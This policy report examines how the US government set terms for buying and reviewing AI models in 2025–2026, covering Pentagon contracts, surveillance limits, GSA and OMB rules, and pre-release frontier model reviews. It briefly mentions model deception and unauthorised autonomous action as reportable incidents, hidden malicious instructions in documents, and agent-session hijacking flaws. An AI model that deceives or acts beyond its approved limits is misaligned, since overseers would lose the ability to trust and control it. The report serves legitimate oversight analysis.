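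The concern extends beyond Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a provision in an annual defence bill that appears to rebuff companies offering missile defence by subscription. Critics feared that these contractors could arbitrarily shut off or restrict a system. The article faults Congress for not addressing the subscription model in surveillance and targeting, including the Maven Smart System.

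Updates also create a problem for the buyer. Hegseth's strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Each new model may behave differently, so each needs testing and approval within that month. A contract should let the Pentagon keep running the old version if the new one fails its tests. It should also set a faster procedure for urgent security fixes, because an approval rule meant to prevent sabotage could otherwise delay the repair of a flaw that an adversary is already exploiting.

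### What the vendor may see

A company can enforce its limits only if it knows how the military uses the model. OpenAI negotiated for engineers with security clearances to work alongside the government, and for cleared safety researchers to be "in the loop". The company says its cloud deployment lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It is unclear from the extracts whether the staff see every request, a sample, or only those a classifier flags, and these would give very different levels of protection.

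MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon's instruction on software development took effect on September 8. Companies whose AI services help write the department's software must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train models outside the department. They must also let designated authorities audit and monitor how people use the service.

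That instruction does not cover intelligence or targeting, but its terms could work there too. Logs could stay on government systems, where cleared company staff would review alerts without removing the data. The contract would also have to state whom those staff may tell about a breach, because their review gives the company little protection if they cannot report to someone there with the power to act.

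### What ends the contract

OpenAI says it may terminate its contract if the government violates the terms. Anthropic was willing, according to Zvi, to let its contract end and help the Pentagon through the transition, but it received the February ultimatum and designation instead. An orderly exit needs a period in which the vendor keeps the service running at an agreed price, with the existing limits still in force.

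Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 also requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to order the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This applies even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can terminate for default, meaning the contractor is at fault and may owe the extra cost of a replacement, or for convenience, which assigns no fault.

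Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That was very likely the intention, but the text is less clear. Section 2 does not demand that suppliers allow all lawful uses; that demand comes from Hegseth's strategy. A company could give up any power to disable its model and still insist, before the sale, that the buyer promise not to use it for domestic surveillance. Section 2 also mostly imposes duties on agencies, which makes it an awkward standard for judging a supplier, and a single refusal to sign is hard to describe as a repeated pattern.

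Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year when they need the company, such as for testing, sharing threat intelligence or a critical mission. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The waivers let an agency keep a model it cannot yet replace. To make waivers less necessary, section 4(a) gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors.

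### Bought location data under each contract

Data brokers sell phone-location records that apps collect, and government agencies can buy them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant when the government demands a person's past location records from a phone company. The Court did not rule on records that the government buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office in 2021 that it bought such data and did not believe it needed a warrant.

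Suppose an Army office buys a set of these records and asks a model to identify everyone who attended a protest outside a base. In a second case, it asks the model to track one named American through the same records.

| Contract wording | Identify everyone at the protest | Follow one named American |
|---|---|---|
| All lawful uses, with no other limit | Allowed if the Pentagon's lawyers find it lawful | Allowed on the same condition |
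| Anthropic's exclusion of mass domestic surveillance | Barred, even if lawful | Probably allowed, since one person is not "mass" |
| OpenAI, February 28 | Unclear | Probably allowed if lawful |
| OpenAI, as amended March 2 | Barred if deliberate | Barred if deliberate |

OpenAI's February wording rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". The Army office could reply that its search was constrained, because it covered one place on one day, and that records anyone can buy are not private. The paragraph also begins "For intelligence activities", so an office that described its work as base security might claim that the paragraph does not apply.

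The March amendment resolves most of this. The Pentagon accepted that the contract prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. For this example, the prohibition is stricter than Anthropic's exclusion because it protects individuals as well as large groups. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

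The amendment may still allow some tracking of Americans. An analyst who tracks a foreign visitor and also picks up the Americans nearby may not be tracking those Americans deliberately. The amendment also opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that the parties did not mean to count a lawful search as surveillance. That reading is weak, since it would leave the mention of commercial data with almost no effect.

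### Is "lawful" a strong enough limit?

The Pentagon bases its case on democratic control. Voters choose the president, Congress controls military funding, and commanders are accountable for their orders, but nobody elected Anthropic's management. If each vendor could set its own rules, a lawful order might succeed on one model and fail on another, and officers would have to plan around the difference.

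The chain of command also has defenders outside the administration. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, writes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to stay responsible and accountable for military AI. He also doubts that people will trust this White House to apply such a policy, since he thinks the administration recognises no constraint on executive power.

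Anthropic can answer that its limits apply only to what the military does with Claude, and that the Pentagon remains free to use another model or build its own. This answer works well in a market with several good suppliers. It was weaker while Claude had no rival on classified systems, because one vendor's refusal could then determine in practice what the military could do.

The objection that "lawful" is too weak a limit combines two problems that call for different remedies. The first, which the location example illustrates, is that the law can fall behind the technology. Agencies could buy location records before modern AI, but connecting millions of them to names and habits took a great deal of labour. A model removes most of that labour, and the law does not automatically change in response. NSPM-11 does not fill the gap, because it forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance.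 *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable to the memorandum but agrees that it leaves open who has authority to draw the line, and thinks Congress should draw it.

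The second problem is reliability. Amodei accepts that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but argues that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. A legal weapon can still work badly, and the developer knows things about its model's reliability that the buyer does not, much as an engine maker knows the temperature at which its engine fails.

The Pentagon can reply that it tests weapons itself and that Directive 3000.09 requires it to, but some of its own decisions weaken that reply. In his strategy, Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. Not all senior officers are in a hurry. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads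 Special Operations Command, said that people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

A limit based on reliability therefore makes most sense if it ends when the model passes agreed tests. The argument supports neither a permanent veto for the vendor nor immediate access for the Pentagon. Limits on surveillance have no such end point, and a statute would secure them better than a contract.

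The Pentagon's conduct undercuts the claim that any limit beyond the law is intolerable. Within days of breaking with Anthropic, it accepted OpenAI's term on commercial data, which probably forbids some things that the law allows. Officials might say the cases differ because OpenAI started by allowing all lawful uses and the Pentagon chose to give something up. That is a real difference in who appears to be in charge, but it matters little to Americans whose records the Army has bought.

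### What the government issued by the autumn deadlines

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Until it does, "Department policy" in OpenAI's contract still means the 2023 rules, however the contract is read. The White House also set a September 3 deadline for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and for a classified annex, and an October 3 deadline for standard testing methods. The public may never see some of this, but an earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.

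Meanwhile the Pentagon has gone ahead with autonomous weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memorandum sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. According to the memorandum, the Pentagon expects to consult Congress on new powers by the end of December, but if legislation does not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

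### What Congress has proposed

Gillibrand introduced her bill on June 2, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It would require Pentagon contracts to include a clause obliging developers of frontier models to report security incidents. They would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign attempts to gain access, compromised suppliers or poisoned data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The defense secretary would designate the models covered, so the duty would depend on the model's significance, not the supplier's size. The Pentagon would have to add the clause to existing contracts within 90 days of enactment.

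The bill also addresses the Army office and its location data. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to identify Americans across datasets, map their movements or associations, or build files on them. It makes an exception for a specific and credible threat to a base, but officials could not invoke it solely because someone had joined a protest. Unlike a clause in a vendor's contract, these limits would apply to every model the Pentagon uses.

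Parts of this agenda have a better chance of passing in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that Congress reliably passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on June 10. Much of the draft's AI text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted, as Liang explains. The text would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system. It would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and it would set up a record of failures and near misses.

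Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That sounds broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's surveillance terms. But Liang finds the draft's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, so its effect on purchased data, for example, could depend on how the Pentagon interprets it.

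The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on June 5, leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures to identify the commander responsible for each use of force. The committee also published a subcommittee draft that would create an incident reporting programme inside the Pentagon. Officials and contractors could use it to report cases where AI caused unintended harm or operated outside its approved limits, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*.

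Congress had not settled the final text in October, when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that only the Senate version provided for an autonomous systems command. The House and Senate also have to negotiate the limits on surveillance and weapons.

The fiscal 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI contractors into its procurement rules, or take similar action, weighing the protection the standards give against the delay they cause. The Pentagon must also create a standard framework for assessing the models it uses, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. That framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Many of the models it uses now will be out of service by then if it keeps to Hegseth's 30-day schedule for new models.

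## Setting conditions for AI sold to civilian agencies

The Pentagon negotiated its AI terms with one developer at a time. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Social Security Administration mostly buy standard commercial products, so the White House influences their terms through instructions that cover every purchase. Its main demand so far is that AI models be truthful and politically neutral. The standard contract clause that followed fourteen months later kept little of the neutrality requirement.

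### How an order becomes a clause

An executive order binds only agencies, so its requirements reach vendors in stages. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues guidance on how to carry out the order, and each agency rewrites its purchasing policy to match. When the agency next buys a model, its contracting officer puts the requirements into the solicitation, the document that invites offers. The requirements bind the winning vendor only when it accepts them as clauses in its contract. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes OMB's guidance as an "intermediate instrument" because it turns broad principles into procedures that officials can follow.

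Trump signed the neutrality order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It directs agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy first and admits uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images.

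Under the second principle, neutrality, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order also tells OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. A vendor with a slanted model might therefore comply by disclosing the slant.

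OMB issued its guidance on December 11, three weeks late, as memorandum M-26-04. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from every LLM vendor:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

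Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency that wants more assurance, such as for a public chatbot, can also ask about training, content filters, bias test results, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. It should avoid demanding model weights.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their policies. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

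Suppose the Social Security Administration orders a $4 million chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and staff find that its answers are slanted. The agency reports the problem, and the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor for decommissioning the chatbot. To support this, OMB tells agencies to label the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". The label could also help a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money.

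### OMB's general rules on using and buying AI

Two earlier OMB memoranda, both issued on April 3, 2025, cover far more than neutrality. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the model's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. A model that recommends which disability claims to reject would qualify, while a chatbot that explains benefit rules probably would not.

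For a high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who operate it and keep a person accountable. People affected by a decision must have a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they must stop any noncompliant high-impact use unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies need information from the vendor to perform these duties, so the contract has to cover them too.

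The second memorandum, M-25-22, governs purchasing. Vendors need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its non-public data. Contracts should set out who owns what the vendor builds for the agency and protect the agency against lock-in, where leaving a supplier is so expensive that the customer has to accept its terms. The protections include transparent pricing, help with the move to a new supplier, and the ability to transfer data and custom models. Agencies should also favour American AI.

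### The General Services Administration's draft clause

These memoranda leave each agency to write its own terms. GSA, whose Schedule contracts many agencies use, tried to write one clause for all agencies and released a draft on March 6, 2026, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA used its routine contract-update process, with a very short comment period, instead of formal rulemaking.

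The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given civilian agencies an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose", which is roughly what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. The model also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but the draft stated that this did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor would apparently have had to switch off its filters, but the model could have kept refusals learned in training. A developer could therefore have kept a restriction by training the model to follow it instead of enforcing it with a filter.

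The data terms put M-25-22 into practice. The government would own its prompts and the model's answers, and vendors could not train on either. Vendor staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary, and the vendor would have to delete it when the contract ended. Agencies could export everything in open formats. Before replacing a model with a major new version, the vendor would have to make a reasonable effort to give the agency 30 days to evaluate both versions side by side.

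The draft allowed only "American AI Systems" and banned components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, the ban could exclude nearly every American model, since most run on chips made in Taiwan and use open-source software with foreign contributors.

The draft also made the prime contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even if that company was not its subcontractor. A small firm that built a chatbot on Claude and ran it on Amazon's servers would have been responsible for both Anthropic's and Amazon's compliance. An agency and a vendor could renegotiate the licence and the data terms in an individual order, but not the rules on origin or neutrality.

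### Two rounds of comments and the final clause

GSA postponed the clause after industry objected, extended the comment period to April 3 and published a second draft on June 17. The new draft limited the licence to the contract's purposes and the model's commercially available functions, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This change removed the civilian version of the all-lawful-uses clause.

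It also divided suppliers into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own duties. Companies between the agency and the developer still disliked it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that integrators cannot guarantee the neutrality of a model that someone else trains. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) pointed out that a contractor might be held responsible for an AI provider that does not know it is supporting a federal contract. Nvidia proposed assigning duties to whoever handles the data, regardless of who wrote the model, and GSA largely adopted this approach.

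GSA issued the final clause on September 28, after receiving more than 75 comments on the June draft. *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (Mondaq, 2026) and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describe the changes.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those where an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Those where an LLM is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
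| Foreign AI | Banned | Maximise use of US-controlled models | Maximise use of US systems protected from foreign control |
| Duties passed down | Prime contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four roles | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Vendor must ensure both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
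| Decommissioning costs after termination | Vendor pays, with no cap | Capped, and only after written notice | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The vendor of the $4 million chatbot would now owe at most $1 million. The clause still overrides the vendor's commercial terms where they conflict. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found commenters relieved but still worried about how the clause will work in practice.

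The clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's regulations that applies to a whole category of contracts. It lasts until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which GSA has promised but had not scheduled in October. For now it applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA will amend its existing Schedule contracts through mass modifications, which send every holder the same changes. Bradley (2026), writing when the first draft was pending, explained that a holder has 60 days to accept a mass modification or risks losing the contract.

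### Models for a dollar

While GSA drafted these terms, agencies were getting the leading models for $1 or less through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates a single price for the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to each executive agency for $1 for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for the same price. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. In September xAI offered 18 months of Grok for 42 cents.

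A vendor that charges an agency a dollar loses almost no revenue directly if the agency cancels. The vendor wants the paid contract that may follow and staff who are used to its product, so the agency can pressure it only by putting that later business in doubt. An agency that pays a dollar is also not in a strong position to demand audit rights or special terms.

The agency becomes more dependent on the model while the price is low. If, hypothetically, 10,000 employees build their work around it and the vendor then charges $20 a month for each of them, renewal costs $2.4 million a year. If the agency refuses, it has to retrain staff and rebuild whatever it connected to the model. It would do better to negotiate the renewal price and the export of its data before it accepts the first year. A low price does help the agency try several models at once and keep the rivals available.

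Nominal prices also weaken the new clause. If the cap on decommissioning costs applied to a $1 order, the vendor would owe at most 25 cents. An agency that wants the penalty to matter should set a minimum sum.

### The link to economy and efficiency

Presidents used contracts for social policy long before AI. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt barred racial discrimination by defence contractors. Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order required contractors to take affirmative action in employment, and it lasted until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's neutrality order uses a similar method for nearly opposite purposes.

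Most modern orders of this kind are based on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, which lets the president set policies to make government purchasing "economical and efficient". In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit allowed Jimmy Carter to require contractors to follow his guidelines on wages and prices. The court required a sufficiently close connection between the order and economy or efficiency, and found one because the order could lower the prices the government paid. But a president cannot use the Act to override other statutes. In 1996 the same court struck down Bill Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labour law.

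Courts applied the Act more strictly to Joe Biden's order of September 2021, which required many contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. The administration argued that sick workers cause delays and raise costs. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits all ruled against the mandate in preliminary proceedings. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act concerns the efficiency of government purchasing and does not let the president manage how contractors run their businesses. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023 but vacated its ruling after Biden withdrew the policy. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement, so a cautious drafter would limit the conditions to the product the government is buying.

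### Speech outside the funded programme

The First Amendment imposes a separate limit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, a statutory condition requiring organisations that took federal money for work against HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Congress may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

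That case concerned grants, and it is less certain how far it applies to purchases. But the Court ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment limits the government's power to end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech.

GSA's final neutrality wording should pass both tests. An agency that pays for factual answers has an obvious interest in their accuracy, and what its own chatbot tells the public is part of the programme. The executive order is more vulnerable because it concerns how developers build their models. A developer usually trains one base model for all its customers, so changing that training to satisfy the government would also change what the model produces for everyone else.

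The government can reply that vendors are free to configure a separate version for agencies. GSA's March draft supported this answer by limiting government tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A clause that penalised a company for its public chatbot's answers, or for its executives' opinions, would probably fail. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are the developer's speech, and a ruling that they are not would weaken the developer's case.

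A clause on safety testing could be narrow or broad. A narrow clause might require the Social Security Administration's vendor to test its chatbot for leaks of personal data, obedience to malicious instructions hidden in documents, and errors about benefits. This would easily meet the efficiency test and raise few speech concerns. A broad clause might require the vendor to test every model it trains for the ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it to anyone. This would mainly benefit the public rather than federal purchasing, and it would cover the vendor's whole business, much as the vaccine mandate covered workers' health. The administration could argue that an attack would be very expensive for the government, but the courts that rejected the mandate would be unlikely to accept such an indirect saving. Testing is conduct, so the speech doctrine matters less unless the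 clause also requires the company to publish statements about its models' dangers.

A clause that requires the biological weapons test only for the model the agency buys can provide much of the broad clause's benefit. If the developer also offers that model to the public, the test protects the public too. The clause would not cover models that the developer never sells to the government.

### How such clauses fail

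The simplest reason a clause fails is that nobody can tell whether the vendor has broken it. An agency can check whether its chatbot gives the right retirement age, but it has no agreed measure of "ideological dogma". OMB suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, an official might ask for a speech supporting a tax cut and one opposing it, and see whether the model refuses one or writes it badly. This detects some bias, but the score depends on which topics the tester picks, and the test doesn't help with questions where the evidence favours one side.

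GSA's "reasonable efforts" standard does not require vendors to guarantee neutrality, so a vendor can document its efforts and still deliver a biased model. Will reports that the government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Officials can therefore still apply a vague standard at their discretion and suspend use of a model even if its vendor has broken no term.

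Another weakness is that vendors largely assess themselves. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok criticised OMB's guidance for relying on self-assessment and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the final GSA clause lets a contractor show it has checked its subcontractors by collecting their attestations and existing audit or certification material. An integrator may therefore pass on a developer's claims about a model that neither the integrator nor the agency has examined. The threat of triple damages discourages lies about facts, such as whether a test took place, but a claim that a model is objective is hard to prove false. The agency's right to run its own tests is the better safeguard, provided it has staff who can design them.

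Compliance can also drive out small vendors. The contractors' association PSC (2026) warned GSA of disproportionate burdens and asked for the clause to take effect in phases. Much of the work costs about the same whatever the order's size: keeping separate records, reporting security incidents within 72 hours and sending daily updates until they are resolved. If this work cost $100,000 a year, it would consume half of a $200,000 order but only 1% of a $10 million one. Small firms also have to compete with models that cost a dollar. Each firm that leaves reduces agencies' alternatives and worsens the lock-in that M-25-22 was meant to prevent. When GSA sends out the mass modification, it will be able to measure the effect by counting the small Schedule holders that decline to sign.

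## Reviewing frontier models before release

Unlike a contract clause, a review before release can cover a model the government never buys. It also lets officials see the model while the developer can still change or delay it. Developers take part voluntarily. Some have let the Commerce Department test their models since 2024, and in June 2026 Trump ordered a second, largely secret process focused on cyber capabilities.

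### The steps in the executive order

Trump's order of June 2, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the process. It put the Treasury in charge together with the National Security Agency (NSA), acting for the Pentagon, and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, acting for Homeland Security. The process has four steps:

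1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting CISA and White House advisers.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
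4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's first release to any other partner, although press reports often describe them as the last month before public release. Because the partner stage has no set length, a developer that follows every step could wait well over a month before releasing its model to the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days before release has also taken part.

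Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials cannot cite the review provisions as authority to license models. Section 5 preserves their powers under other statutes. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export control law against two Anthropic models. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. If a reviewer leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to rely on its access agreement or another law.

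### The draft Trump rejected in May

The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows 30 and adds a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary.

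A longer review costs the developer more because a model earns nothing until it is released. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $127 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, a 14-day delay would have cost the company about $180 million in revenue, a 30-day delay $380 million and a 90-day delay $1.1 billion.

Reports disagree on whether the draft made testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes its 90-day testing as mandatory, while Lennett calls the draft "nearly identical" to the voluntary order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* places the mandatory version in an early, unsigned draft, so officials probably dropped the requirement before the planned signing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in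 early May some officials already wanted only a first look at new models, without power to block a release.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was ready by the August 1 deadline. The order had told officials to design it with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies also attended.

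The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on conversations with people who attended the meetings. They said a covered model must be closed (its developer does not release the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

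On this account, the framework differs from the order in two ways. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, while the framework's "national security risks" could include biological weapons. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the order does not.

The government has not published a list of participants. It announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and neither side has to disclose that a review took place. Officials had promised companies a public event in August but had still not published the framework when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on October 13.

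Companies have confirmed some form of early government access for at least four models.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | Release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | It showed officials the model's capabilities and limited the first release at their request | June 26 to vetted partners; July 9 to the public |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | It gave the government access before release | Google disclosed the access on July 21 |
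| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | It submitted the model for voluntary review | In phases from September 3 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | It was giving the government early access | Announced September 30, for vetted cybersecurity experts only |

The first two reviews came before the framework was ready. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman confirmed the Astra review and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Neither side appears to have published the review's dates. A full 30-day review before the phased release reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) would have had to start by August 4, the day of the briefing.

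The order sets no consequence for a bad result. Officials could ask the developer to add safeguards, delay the release or choose fewer partners, but the developer could refuse. Officials would need another power, such as export control, to stop the release. Nobody has disclosed a bad result under the framework, so there is no public example of how officials would respond. Google withheld Argon from the public but presented this as its own precaution, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

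### GPT-5.6 on the calendar

GPT-5.6 has the most complete set of public dates, although OpenAI released it while officials were still writing the framework.

- June 2: Trump signs the order.
- June 25: Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, responsible for cyber and science policy, want OpenAI to release the model only to partners the government approves. Axios calls it the first such request to an American AI company before a launch.
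- June 26: OpenAI releases the model to a small group of partners and shares their details with the government.
- July 7: The White House says that it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model.
- July 9: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public.

The partner stage lasted 13 days. If the government had first taken its full 30 days, OpenAI would have had to submit the model by May 27, six days before the order existed. A developer that expects the same two stages and wants to launch on March 1, 2027 would need to submit its model by January 17.

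OpenAI and the White House described the government's role differently. Altman told employees that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. His account and the White House statement of July 7 can both be true if officials approved the early partners but left the public launch to OpenAI. Altman said publicly that he did not object to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI complied but warned that this degree of oversight should not become permanent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

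### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the older arrangement. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*), but Meta is not one of the five companies taking part.

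CAISI's testers get access to models before release and look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. By May they had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. The testing can also help developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

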